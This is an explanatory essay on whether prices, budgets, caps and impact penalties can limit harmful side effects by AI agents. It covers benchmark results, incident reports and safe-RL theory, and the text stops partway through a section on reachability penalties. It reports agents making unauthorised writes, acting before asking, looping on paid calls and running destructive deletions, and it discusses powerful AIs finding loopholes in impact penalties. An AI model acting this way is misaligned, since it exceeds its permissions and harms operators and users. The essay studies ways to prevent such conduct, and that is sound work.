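# Can Attaching Prices to an AI Agent's Actions Limit Harmful Side Effects?

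## What side effects, prices and budgets are

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by repeatedly observing its surroundings and taking an action. Most current agents consist of a large language model connected to tools, which are functions such as "send this email", "run this command" or "update this record". When the agent stops, a person or another program scores how well it did the task. Developers train agents to score higher, and companies compare scores when they choose an agent to deploy.

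Attaching prices to an agent's actions is one proposal for limiting the damage it does while pursuing a high score. Each action that might do harm has a price, which is either subtracted from the agent's score or taken from a limited budget. The idea comes from economics, where a tax on pollution works similarly. An older line of AI research instead penalises the agent for any change it makes to the world. Some recent systems compute a price for each tool call before the call runs. Whether any of these methods limits harm well enough to rely on is still an open question.

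### Side effects and externalities

A side effect is a change that the agent causes but its task did not call for. It is harmful if people would object to it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early research agenda on accidents in machine learning, gives the usual example. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, even if nothing malfunctions. The vase has a weight of zero in the robot's score, so saving half a second outweighs breaking any number of vases.

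The designer can subtract points for broken vases, but Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could list and penalise every possible disruption, including damage to electrical sockets and walls. They also argued that side effects are likely to be bad on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings more or less to their liking and an arbitrary change is more likely to spoil something than to improve it. They suggested giving the agent a limited "budget" of impact as one possible remedy.

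Economists have a related concept, the externality, which is a cost that falls on someone other than the person who decides to act. Suppose a factory owner can earn £50 from one more batch of goods, and the smoke from that batch does £80 of damage to the neighbours. The owner runs the batch because the neighbours bear the damage. The English economist Arthur Pigou set out the standard remedy in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). It is now called a Pigouvian tax, and it charges the actor an amount equal to the harm to others. With a tax of £80, the owner would lose £30 on this batch and so would not run it. A batch that earned £100 and did the same damage would still go ahead, as it should, because the gain exceeds the damage. The regulator does not have to ban smoke or decide which batches are worthwhile, but it does have to know the size of the harm (more exactly, the harm from one more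 unit of output, at the level of output that is best overall), which is often difficult.

Amodei and colleagues treated avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, since an agent has no reason to hold back from a change that everybody welcomes. The proxy can fail in both directions. An agent that fixes a broken link while editing a web page causes a side effect that nobody minds. An agent whose task is to send a million marketing emails annoys many people without causing a side effect, because the annoyance results from the task itself. A charge on harm would in principle handle both cases correctly, unlike a charge on side effects, but someone has to estimate the harm.

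The factory analogy is also inexact. A factory owner already pays for wages and coal, so the tax only has to add the harm that smoke does to the neighbours. An agent scored only on its task has none of its costs counted, not even those that fall on its operator, the person or company that deploys it and answers for its budget. The operator pays the cloud bill and loses the data, but neither loss lowers the agent's score. Prices on an agent's actions therefore have to cover the operator's losses as well as everyone else's.

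### How often agents overstep

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduced SABENCH, a benchmark that measures side effects in ordinary office work. Its 201 tasks involve email, calendars and support tickets. The requests are benign, and nobody is trying to trick the agent. Each task comes with a list of the changes, or "writes", that the user has authorised. A program judges each run without using a language model. It extracts every write the agent made and counts the unauthorised ones as violations, except for a few bookkeeping writes that the benchmark always permits. It also replays the writes from the starting state to check whether the agent reached the goal, so an agent can pass on the goal and fail on authorisation in the same run.

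The tasks contain traps familiar from office work. In one, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice has sent two messages with that subject. The agent should ask which one the user means, and any write before asking counts as a violation. In another, a look-alike email from a different sender sits near the right one. In a third, the user wants a meeting moved, but the attendees include outside partners who would receive invitations that nobody asked the agent to send. In a fourth, the user wants a reply to a customer about an outage, and the agent also comments on a linked internal ticket that is open.

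Eleven models attempted every task once, for a total of 2,211 runs. They met the goal in 89.2% of runs and made at least one unauthorised write in 15.2%. Of the runs that met the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised write. About half of the violating runs had effects visible outside the organisation.

Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorised writes in 5.5% of its runs, GPT-5.4 in 7.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 13.4% and Qwen 3.5 Plus in 25.9%. Task ability does not explain the spread. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the goal about equally often (87.6% and 88.1%), but DeepSeek made unauthorised writes in 23.9% of its runs, about three times GPT-5.4's rate.

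The 12.8% figure needs some care because SABENCH sets no goal conditions for ambiguous requests, so every run on them counts as having met the goal, even if the model guessed. On the 156 tasks with a definite goal, 4.1% of the successful runs contained an unauthorised write. Violations were much more common on ambiguous tasks, where models wrote before asking in 38.8% of runs, compared with a violation rate of 8.4% on the other tasks. This happened even though the system instructions told every model to ask a short question instead of guessing.

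SABENCH also measures breaches of authorisation, not realised damage, as Tan and colleagues say. A stray comment on an internal ticket counts as much as a confidential email to the wrong client. If only writes visible to outsiders count, the overall rate drops to 7.6%. The boundary seems sensible, since three outside annotators reviewed a sample of writes and, where they reached a clear majority, agreed with the checking program on 72 of 78. But a price has to reflect the size of the harm, and a breach rate gives only the frequency of overstepping, so nobody could derive a schedule of charges from these results. The models also have newer successors, and the rates apply to office work, not to other tasks such as programming.

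On a subset of 115 tasks, the researchers instructed the models to confirm before acting. This cut unauthorised writes by 52 to 71% in three models, but it also lowered the share of goals completed by 13 to 17 percentage points. An agent that asks about everything is safe but not very useful, so the hope is that prices would slow it down only where the likely harm justifies it.

Outside the laboratory, the evidence is plentiful but mostly anecdotal. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a report by Cyera, which sells security software for AI systems, catalogues 188 cases in which agents did damage without any attacker. The list gives no rate, because nobody knows how many runs passed without incident. It does establish that agents in real deployments cause damage, and not only breaches of permission.

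### Prices, budgets and caps

A price is an amount charged for an action, either subtracted from the agent's score or drawn from its budget. A budget is the total the agent may spend on priced actions within a task or a period. A cap is a fixed limit on a quantity, such as rows deleted or money refunded, that the agent cannot pay to exceed. An agent has no use of its own for money, so a price affects its behaviour only if it enters the score that training or instructions direct the agent to maximise, or if software outside the agent keeps the account and blocks the action when the balance runs out.

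A spending arrangement can easily look like a limit without being one. In August, Fortune (2026) interviewed Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the billing-software company Maxio, whose agent had run up $1,000 in charges over a weekend. The agent drew on a prepaid wallet of tokens, the units of text by which model providers bill. *The token wallet that refilled itself* (Churchill, 2026) reports that Jenkins had set the wallet to charge a card another $1,000 whenever the balance reached zero. A cap would have stopped the work at that point. With the automatic refill, the agent didn't even have a budget, because there was no limit on its total spending.

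People also use "budget" for three largely unrelated quantities: the money an agent spends on computation, the number of actions it takes, and the expected harm it may cause. Spending on computation is the one that has made the news, and it is the easiest to limit because the provider already meters it.

The best-known case appeared in Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a September report from Google Cloud's security business, and reached a wider audience through Pogorelec's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026). Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026) retells it in some detail. A global financial-services company had deployed an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger, with permission to read and write directly in the internal billing databases. The agent came upon a corrupted null value, a damaged database entry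 that should have marked an empty field, and the formatting tool it called to deal with the record failed. The agent, which nobody had attacked, kept attempting corrections in a loop instead of stopping or passing the problem to a person. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 expensive calls to paid services, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions.

Churchill, whose small company runs its own fleet of agents, concludes that a limit has to apply before each billable action and stop the agent, because dashboards and spending alerts only show money after it is spent. This is right as far as the bill is concerned, and alerts may be slower than people assume. InfoQ (2026) reported that the activity log on Amazon's cloud service records a call to a model within minutes, but the cost appears in the billing data a day later. A spending alert would have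 come long after the accounting agent's hour was over.

A spending limit does much less to prevent the damage. The agent's calls averaged a little over $3 each, so a hard limit of $1,000 would have stopped it after about 300 calls and saved $49,000. But the agent had write access to live billing databases, and any correction it attempted during those 300 calls could have corrupted a customer's account. Fewer attempts presumably mean less disruption, but the limit doesn't restrict what a single write can do. Churchill in effect accepts this by treating the agent's permissions as a separate matter. An agent that could only propose ledger corrections, for a person or a second check to apply, could not have changed the live data however long it looped.

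An agent can do serious damage with a single action that costs almost nothing to compute. Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolation, describes a coding agent that wiped a developer's entire Mac by running one command to delete everything in the home folder.

Suppose the agent takes *n* actions, and action *i* uses an amount *c*ᵢ of computation and does expected harm *h*ᵢ. Expected harm is the sum of the possible losses, each multiplied by its probability.

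- A spending cap *C* keeps the sum of the *c*ᵢ at or below *C*. It limits the sum of the *h*ᵢ only if there is some ceiling on harm per dollar of computation, and for a delete command there is no useful one.
- A cap of *N* actions limits total expected harm to *N* × *h*max, where *h*max is the most that any single action can do. This is reassuring for an agent that can only comment on tickets. For an agent that can erase a disk it is close to worthless.
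- An allowance *H* on the sum of the *h*ᵢ limits expected harm directly, whatever the actions cost and however many there are.

The allowance is clearly the right choice if the aim is to reduce damage, but no meter can measure expected harm. A person or program has to estimate every *h*ᵢ, and the allowance protects people only as well as those estimates do. It also limits only average harm, so it treats a certain loss of 2 the same as a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 2,000, since both have an expected harm of 2.

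### An agent that frees disk space

Suppose an operator tells an agent to free disk space on a company server, and the agent has three ways to do it. It can archive files by moving them to cheaper storage, where people can still retrieve them. It can delete files that look old. Or it can drop a database table, which removes the table and every record in it.

| Option | Task value | Expected harm |
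|---|---|---|
| Archive files | 6 | 0 |
| Delete files that look old | 9 | 2 |
| Drop a whole table | 10 | 20 |

The numbers are invented. Task value is the score the agent earns for the space it frees, and expected harm is in the same units so the two can be compared. The expected harm of 20 for dropping the table could come from a one-in-ten chance that colleagues still need the records, with a loss of 200 if they do. The 2 for deleting old-looking files could come from a one-in-ten chance of losing something worth 20.

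An agent scored on task value alone drops the table. This gains one point over deleting the old files but raises the expected harm by 18. A spending cap would not change the choice, since each option needs very little computation. A tight limit on the number of actions could make matters worse, because archiving requires copying the files, checking the copies and then removing the originals, while dropping the table takes a single command.

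## How prices and budgets change an agent's choice

An operator who wants the agent to leave that table alone can put a price on expected harm or set a limit on it. With a price, the agent maximises *v* − λ*h*, where *v* is task value, *h* is expected harm and λ is the price of one unit of harm, so every unit of harm counts against an action. With a limit, the agent maximises *v* alone but has to keep *h* at or below some number *H*, so harm affects its choice only when an action would push *h* above *H*.

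The table gives the score *v* − λ*h* of each option at three prices.

| Option | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive files | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Delete files that look old | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Drop a whole table | 10 | −10 | −30 |

At λ = 0 the agent drops the table, at λ = 1 it deletes the old files, and at λ = 2 it archives them. Dropping the table earns one point more than deleting the files but does 18 more units of harm, so the agent switches to deleting once λ passes 1/18, or about 0.056. Deleting earns three points more than archiving but does two more units of harm, so the agent switches to archiving once λ passes 1.5. Between those two values the agent deletes the files, so an operator who wants this result can misjudge λ by a wide margin and still get it.

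The example measures harm and task value in the same units, so λ = 1 is the Pigouvian price, and deleting is the best choice overall with a net worth of 7. An operator might still want less harm than that, perhaps because a contract requires it or because nobody trusts the conversion of lost files into points. Suppose the operator limits average harm to 1 per job. Archiving every time earns 6, and deleting every time breaks the limit. But an agent that tosses a coin before each job, deleting on heads and archiving on tails, does an average harm of 1 and earns an average of 7.5. No other mixture does better. (An agent that spent the whole allowance on dropping tables could do so in one job out of twenty, and would average 6.2.)

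No single price makes a non-random agent behave like this. At prices below 1.5 it always deletes, and above 1.5 it always archives. At exactly 1.5 both options score 6, so the agent has no reason to prefer either one or to alternate between them.

### Limits over many steps

Freeing disk space is a single decision here, but most agents take long sequences of actions in which early ones affect what is possible later. The standard model is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability of every next state, and a reward for each step. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost for each step and a limit on the total. *SHAPO* (2026), a recent paper on safe exploration, sets out the problem in the usual way:

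maximise E[Σ γᵗ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ *c*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)] ≤ *H*

Here *r* is the reward and *c* the cost of taking action *a*ₜ in state *s*ₜ, E is the average over everything that might happen, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less. If the reward is task value and the cost is expected harm, this is the version of the agent's problem with a limit on harm.

In an ordinary Markov decision process, at least one of the best policies is always non-random. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, draws on Eitan Altman's 1999 book to explain why the best policy may have to randomise once there is a limit. An agent that never does can lose as much as the whole gap between the best policy and the worst. Ross (1989), in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, proved, for long-run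 averages in finite problems, that an agent facing *K* limits never needs to randomise in more than *K* states, so an agent with a single limit on harm needs to randomise in at most one.

Even one coin toss may be hard to defend. An operator whose agent has deleted a colleague's files would presumably not want to explain that the agent chose at random. Szepesvári raises this objection about accountability, but adds that ruling out randomness makes the mathematics much harder. Checking whether any non-random policy meets a set of limits is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every large case.

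A budget that covers several jobs can sometimes replace the coin. If the disk-space agent has two jobs and a harm budget of 2 for both, it can delete files in one and archive in the other, for a total of 15, again an average of 7.5 per job. Nothing is random, and an auditor can see why the agent acted differently the second time. The drawback is that the agent has to save its budget for the job where it is most useful. If deleting would free far more space in the second job, an agent that deletes at the first opportunity wastes its budget.

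### The shadow price and how to find it

The shadow price of a limit is the extra task value the agent could earn if the operator relaxed the limit by one unit. In the disk-space example, the best achievable average task value is 6 + 1.5*H* for limits up to 2, because raising the limit lets the agent replace some archiving with deleting. From 2 to 20, it is 9 + (*H* − 2)/18, as the agent replaces some deleting with table drops. The shadow price is therefore 1.5 at a limit of 1, but only 1/18 at a limit of 10. If λ equals the shadow price, the agent gains nothing by breaking the limit.

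An operator can use this to see what they would lose by setting a stricter limit. *CLAUSE* (2025) applies the idea to an agent that answers questions by searching a network of linked facts, with separate budgets for text, waiting time and the size of the search. Each budget has its own λ, equal to the gain in accuracy from one more unit of that resource.

Usually nobody knows the shadow price in advance, so a training program finds it by trial. After each round it applies the update

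λ ← max(0, λ + η(*h* − *H*))

where *h* is the harm in that round and η (eta) is a small step size. If harm exceeds the limit, λ rises. If harm falls short, λ declines, though never below zero.

With *H* = 1, η = 0.2 and a starting price of zero, the agent drops the table in the first job, which does 20 units of expected harm and raises λ to 3.8. It archives in the next twelve jobs, and λ falls by 0.2 each time. When λ reaches 1.4, the agent deletes files, which raises λ to 1.6. From then on it alternates between archiving and deleting. Its long-run average is the half-and-half mixture, reached without the operator having to calculate it.

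One problem with this is that the program learned the price by letting the agent drop a table. That is harmless in a simulation, but on a live server the operator should start with a high price and let it fall. If λ starts at 2, under the same rule it never falls to the prices at which the agent drops tables. The other problem is that the agent's policy never stops changing. If the operator stops training just after λ has fallen to 1.4 and deploys the current policy, the agent will delete files in every job and do twice the permitted harm.

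Researchers in safe reinforcement learning, who train agents by trial and error under limits, have known about this oscillation for some time. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) adjusts the policy quickly and raises λ slowly until the agent meets the limit. Szepesvári argues that λ should instead move faster than the policy, and shows a small simulation in which the policy otherwise keeps swinging between extremes. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023) blame the oscillation for broken limits and sensitivity to settings, and develop methods to deal with it.

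Safe RLHF brought the same machinery to language models in 2023. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model towards answers that people prefer. Safe RLHF uses two scoring models, one trained on people's judgements of helpfulness and the other on their judgements of harm. It then maximises helpfulness while keeping average harm below a threshold, and adjusts λ as training proceeds. Its successors mostly change how λ is set. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the moving λ with a fixed penalty. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) keeps it moving, but modifies the updates so that the final policy converges, and not only the average over training. (Calibrated Collective Oversight, which belongs to the research on impact penalties, tunes λ while the agent is at work.)

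Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, find λ without retraining the model. In the version with the best results, the system samples several answers to a prompt and picks the one with the highest helpfulness minus λ times harm. Average harm never increases as λ rises, so a binary search using a small set of prompts can find the smallest λ that keeps average harm within the limit. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, that value was 0.6. Larger values also met the limit but reduced helpfulness more than necessary.

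When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, however, it gave them similar ratings whether λ was zero, 0.6 or higher. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness were strongly correlated (0.73, against 0.13 for the dedicated scoring models). This is plausible, but the result also shows how much the meaning of a shadow price depends on how harm is measured. The search found the correct price for what one particular scoring model counts as harmful.

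### When a price can replace a limit

If the agent may randomise, prices and limits are nearly equivalent. Mixing two policies mixes their task values and harms in the same proportions, so the achievable combinations form a convex set, one without dents. Some λ therefore gives the limited problem and the priced problem the same best value, provided that at least one policy keeps harm strictly below the limit. Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* proves a version that replaces this proviso with other conditions. In the disk-space example, the agent scores 6 at λ = 1.5, and adding 1.5 for the permitted unit of harm gives 7.5, the same value as under the limit.

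Having a safe option also limits how high the price can go. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) proves that the shadow price is at most the value lost by choosing the safe policy, divided by that policy's margin below the limit. Archiving loses 1.5 points compared with the best mixture and stays one unit below the limit, so the bound is 1.5, which in this example is also the exact shadow price. An operator who adds a better safe option, such as faster archiving, lowers the price needed to enforce the same limit.

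At λ = 1.5 the mixture is one of the best policies, but always deleting and always archiving score just as well, so the price alone doesn't determine which policy the agent follows. Language models partly avoid this problem because they choose at random anyway. Safe RLHF and its successors penalise the model for straying from its original distribution of answers, which keeps some randomness in the best policy. Suppose the disk-space agent similarly picks each option with probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score. At λ = 1.5 it archives and deletes equally often and almost never drops the table, so in this case one price does produce the right mixture.

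If the agent cannot choose randomly between options, there may be no suitable price. Suppose it gains a fourth option, deleting only temporary files, with a task value of 7 and an expected harm of 1. This is the best single choice if the operator wants expected harm no greater than 1, but no price makes the agent choose it. It beats archiving only if λ is below 1, and it beats deleting all the old-looking files only if λ is above 2.

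*Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a mathematical example of the same failure. The task is to minimise cos *x* between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin *x* below a limit. Any penalty weight below 1 gives the answer π/2, which breaks the limit, and any weight above 1 gives 0, which is far more cautious than necessary. Penalties of this kind can't reach points that lie in a dent in the trade-off curve. The only way to know whether the curve has a dent at the chosen limit is to solve the problem with that limit imposed, which makes the penalty unnecessary.

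One remedy is to charge only for harm above the limit. With a free allowance of 1 and a price of 3 per unit beyond it, deleting temporary files scores 7, deleting all the old-looking files scores 9 − 3 = 6, and archiving still scores 6. The agent now deletes only the temporary files, which no flat price could make it do. If it can randomise and the charge applies to average harm, it chooses the half-and-half mixture at any price above 1.5. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties on violations from their criticism for this reason.

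Their other objections are practical. One task required removing at least half of a network's parameters, and finding an acceptable penalty weight took seven full training runs, while a method that used the limit directly needed only one. They also argue that it is easier to hold people to a limit than to a penalty weight. If an operator raises the permitted harm from 1 to 2, everyone can see that the standard has dropped, but lowering the penalty weight λ from 1.6 to 1.4 looks like routine tuning. In the disk-space example, that change raises a non-random agent's expected harm from 0 to 2 units per job.

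### Average harm and harm in a single run

A limit on average harm allows some very bad runs. An agent that archives in nineteen jobs and drops the table in the twentieth has an average expected harm of exactly 1, which is within the limit. This mixture is a poor choice with the original numbers, but if dropping the table were worth 100 points instead of 10, it would be the best policy the limit allows, averaging 10.7 points per job.

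*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind the binary search, tested giving extra weight to the worst outcomes. One version counted only the most harmful part of the distribution of answers. The harm-scoring model used in training rated 97% of the resulting model's answers safe, against 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the model before either treatment. Compared with Safe RLHF, its worst answers were considerably less harmful, but its average harm score was slightly worse and it was somewhat less helpful. On a separate set of harmful requests, an outside judge preferred its answers in 29% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 25%, a small difference. It's therefore unclear how much of the improvement in the worst answers carries over to unfamiliar requests.

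A stricter approach applies the limit to every run. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh et al., 2025) does this by making the remaining budget part of the state. The budget starts at *H*, each harmful step reduces it, and once it runs out the task score becomes infinitely bad (in practice, very bad). Harm can't be negative, so the agent can't regain any of the budget. A policy that solves this problem exactly stays within budget with probability one. In tests, the method produced safe answers 91% of the time with Alpaca-7B and 100% of the time with Beaver-7B-v3. It presumably fell short with Alpaca-7B because it searches a limited number of candidate answers instead of solving the problem exactly.

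Applying the limit to every run reduces task value. If the disk-space agent may do at most 1 unit of expected harm in any job, only archiving qualifies among the original three options, and it yields 6 instead of 7.5. The operator must also decide whether the limit applies to expected or actual harm. Under a limit of 20 on actual harm, the agent could always delete old files, which can lose at most 20, but could never drop the table, which could lose 200. A limit of 1 on actual harm would rule out both, however unlikely the loss.

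### Prices in training and charges at a gate

Including a price in the score during training changes what the agent tends to do. To the extent that this training generalises, the agent keeps avoiding harm where nobody is measuring it. A gate, the software outside the agent that checks each action before it runs, doesn't change the agent's tendencies. An agent trained on task value alone still ranks dropping the table first. It requests the drop, and if the balance is too low, the gate refuses and the agent moves on to its next choice. The agent's aims stay the same, and it isn't charged for an action that bypasses the gate.

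A gate has the advantage of not depending on what the agent has learned. If it deducts each charge before the action runs, it can guarantee that the recorded charges never exceed the budget. Training can't guarantee this, because an agent that kept to a limit in training may exceed it in different situations after deployment.

However, a budget alone doesn't make an agent economize. An agent with a budget of 20 for a single job will drop the table, because the budget covers the charge and the agent has no use for what is left over. An agent trained at λ = 1 would have given up the extra point of task value to avoid 18 units of harm. A budget has that effect only if the unspent balance counts towards the score, or if the agent expects to need it later and can plan for that. Choosing among sampled answers, as Chittepu and colleagues do, is something of a hybrid. The model keeps its old tendencies,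 but the selection step weighs harm at every price, not only when the budget runs out.

### Weitzman's comparison of prices and quantities

The economics paper *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) analyzes when a regulator should set a price and when it should set a limit. In its model, the regulator wants a firm to produce some amount *q* of a good such as clean air. The regulator can order a quantity, or announce a price and let the firm decide how much to produce. If the regulator knows the benefits *B*(*q*) and the costs *C*(*q*), both methods give the same result. The results differ when the regulator has to choose before knowing the costs and can't revise the choice for a while.

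For an AI agent, *q* is the amount of harm it avoids, *B* is what avoiding it is worth to people, and *C* is the task value the agent gives up. The operator is unsure of *C* because some jobs suffer much more than others from extra care. Weitzman's formula for the expected advantage of a price over a quantity is

Δ ≈ σ²*B*″/(2*C*″²) + σ²/(2*C*″)

Here σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. *C*″ is the rate at which marginal cost rises, and *B*″, which is negative, is the rate at which marginal benefit changes. A firm facing a price produces less if marginal cost turns out higher than expected, and more if it turns out lower. These adjustments save money, which gives the second term. They also make the quantity unpredictable, which does damage when benefits are sharply curved and gives the first term. The price is better if *C*″ + *B*″ is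 positive, and the quantity is better if the sum is negative. When the quantity being controlled is harm, a limit is better if each further unit of damage is much worse than the one before.

Suppose an agent can delete any number of gigabytes of old data. Once it has deleted 5, the task value of deleting one more is either 7 or 3, with equal probability, so σ² = 4. In both cases, that value falls by 1 with each gigabyte deleted, so *C*″ = 1. The operator doesn't know which case applies. With a price of 5 per gigabyte, the agent deletes 7 gigabytes in the higher-value case and 3 in the other. With a cap of 5 gigabytes instead, it deletes 5 in both cases.

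If deleting each gigabyte does 5 units of harm, *B*″ is zero and Δ is 2, so the price is better because it lets the agent delete more when the space is worth more. If the harm per gigabyte is 5 units at the same point but rises by 2 with each further gigabyte, *B*″ is −2 and Δ is −2, so the cap is better by the same amount. With a price, the agent still responds to the value of the space, but on days when it deletes 7 gigabytes, deleting the last two does more harm than the space is worth.

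The formula assumes that errors about cost are small enough for quadratic curves to describe costs and benefits near the best quantity. It also assumes that these errors shift marginal cost up or down without changing its slope, and that they are independent of errors about benefits. Weitzman compares a price with an exact quantity, which matches a cap only if the agent uses the whole cap. The choice between price and quantity would not matter if the regulator could adjust either one continually and the firm responded at once. Automatically updating λ comes close to that for small, frequent harms, but it comes too late to prevent a harm like a dropped table.

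### Rare, very large harms

Weitzman's result seems to favor quantity limits over prices for agents that might do something terrible. He concluded that prices can be a "disastrous" choice far more often than quantities can, because Δ, the advantage of prices over quantities, falls without limit when harm rises very steeply or when marginal cost is almost flat. He noted that it doesn't pay to "fool around" with prices in emergencies. He also warned that without smooth, convex curves there may be no price that produces the desired quantity. Dropping a table is an all-or-nothing action, so there may be no price at which an agent chooses to delete only temporary files instead.

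The size of the worst case is a weaker argument for a cap than it appears, because a harm can be rare and very large without marginal harm rising steeply. If each action carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 2,000, the tenth adds 2 to expected harm, just as the first did. Marginal harm is then flat, and Weitzman's rule favours a price. The argument for a cap is stronger when losses compound, because marginal harm then rises steeply. For example, deleting one of two backups may do almost no damage, but deleting the other makes the data unrecoverable. The same holds if the operator could survive one loss of 2,000 but not two.

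The formula also leaves out errors about benefits, here the size of the harm, because to a first approximation they hurt both instruments equally. But operators are most unsure about the size of the harm, and for an AI agent these errors are probably the main problem. Suppose the program that estimates harm puts the chance that colleagues need the table at one in a thousand, when it is really one in ten. It records an expected harm of 0.2 instead of 20, so at λ = 1 dropping the table scores 9.8 and beats every other option. The operator would have to raise λ above 20 to prevent this, but the agent stops deleting old files at λ = 1.5, so it would then be useless for anything but archiving.

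A budget of 1 unit of expected harm fails in the same way, because the recorded 0.2 fits within it. A cap of zero on dropped tables works, since it needs no estimate of harm. So in this case, quantity limits have an advantage only when they apply to things software can count, such as tables and rows, and not to estimated harm. Weitzman makes a related point about mines that pollute nearby water. What seeps into the ground is hard to measure, but an inspector can check whether the mine has installed the required equipment. Similarly, a gate can check that a recent backup exists more reliably than it can estimate the harm a deletion will do.

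The case for limiting quantities is even stronger if an action's benefit and harm rise together. Dropping a large table frees a lot of space, but the table probably also holds more records that somebody needs. Under a fixed price per table, the agent would be most willing to drop the tables that people need most.

Prices do better relative to budgets when one operator runs many agents on different jobs. Suppose four agents share the deletion work equally in the steep version of the gigabyte example, and their errors about cost are independent. Δ rises from −2 to +1 because a single price shifts deletions to the jobs where space is most valuable, while the agents' fluctuations partly cancel out. If the errors are perfectly correlated, Δ returns to −2. Agents built on the same model may do different jobs, so their costs could well be independent. But they are likely to share any blind spot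 about harm, and the formula leaves that out.

An operator can cap some actions and price others. In Weitzman's example of a mixed scheme, the regulator sets a quota for fish from a large lake, where the cost of catching each additional fish is nearly constant, and a price for fish from a small pond, where that cost rises quickly. Similarly, the disk-space agent's operator might set a cap of zero on dropped tables and a price on deleted files, where a mistake costs about 20 and the operator can correct the price the next day.

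## Impact regularisation, or penalising change

A price on dropping the table fails if the estimate of harm is wrong, and a cap works only if the operator thought of tables beforehand. Impact regularisation tries to avoid both problems. It subtracts a penalty from the agent's score, and the penalty grows with how much the agent changes the world, whatever the change is. Nobody has to list the possible harms or say how bad each one would be. In their review *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) describe this research as concerned with the "do nothing else" part of a task.

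Most proposals have the same form:

score = task reward − λ × (distance between the actual state and a baseline state)

The designer must choose a baseline, a measure of distance and the weight λ, and researchers have found problems with the obvious choice for each.

### Armstrong and Levinstein's low-impact AI

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, were thinking of an AI powerful enough to be dangerous with almost any goal. An AI of that kind told to filter spam might shut down the internet. They proposed that it should maximise

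*U* = *u* − μ*R*

where *u* is the score for the task, *R* is the penalty for impact and μ is its weight. The task score has an upper bound that is fairly easy to approach, so a huge gain on the task can never pay for a huge impact. The penalty has no such bound.

Their baseline is the world in which nobody switched the AI on. To make this a real possibility, they imagine sending the start signal through a wire that has a tiny chance of failing. If *X* is the event that the signal arrives and ¬*X* the event that it doesn't, the AI should keep the likely future given *X* close to the likely future given ¬*X*.

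Taken literally this is impossible, because any action moves some atoms and the differences spread. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe the world by a very large number of unrelated variables, perhaps billions. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds with the same values on every variable count as the same world. If *V* is a full list of values, one possible penalty is

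*R* = max over *V* of |P(*V* | *X*) − P(*V* | ¬*X*)|

The variables don't have to be important in themselves. The hope is that an AI can't gain great power without disturbing some of them, and that every added variable makes a loophole harder to find.

Comparing probabilities also avoids large penalties for chance effects. Suppose the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, and the meal changes their vote and decides a very close election. The AI couldn't have predicted this, so making the breakfast hardly changes the probability of either result, and the penalty stays small.

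Getting useful work out of such an AI is harder. The designer could start with a very large μ, at which the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI does something helpful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that after a million reductions with no action from the AI, the next one might skip the safe range and lead to dangerous behaviour. There may not be a safe range at all, since even the news that an AI had done something could affect economic policy and later AI research.

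One way round this is to exempt the AI's answer from the penalty, which confines the risk to the answer but doesn't make the answer safe. Another splits a task, such as aiming a laser at an approaching asteroid, between two AIs. One supplies the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical, and each AI's objective counts only worlds in which the other is switched off. The laser would miss in those worlds, so giving the correct coordinate has little impact there. Because both AIs are actually on, the laser hits the asteroid.

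However, many AIs that each have a low impact may together have a large one that the designer doesn't want. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to what the others produce, but they call this a patch, not a principled solution. Their proposal was theoretical, and they didn't test any of the penalties.

### Measuring lost options

Later researchers found penalties that a program could compute, at least in very small worlds. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure which states the agent can still get to. The reachability of state *y* from state *x* is

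reach(*x*, *y*) = max over policies of E[γᴺ]

where *N* is the number of steps the agent needs and γ is at most 1. If γ is 1, this is the agent's best chance of ever getting from *x* to *y*. If γ is lower, slow routes count for less.

The simplest penalty built on this is unreachability, or 1 − reach(current state, baseline state). Its fault is that any irreversible action brings the maximum penalty of 1. Breaking a hundred vases costs the same as breaking one, so an agent that has broken one has no reason to spare the rest. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all possible states *s*:

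*d* = (1/number of states) × Σₛ max(reach(baseline, *s*) − reach(current, *s*), 0)

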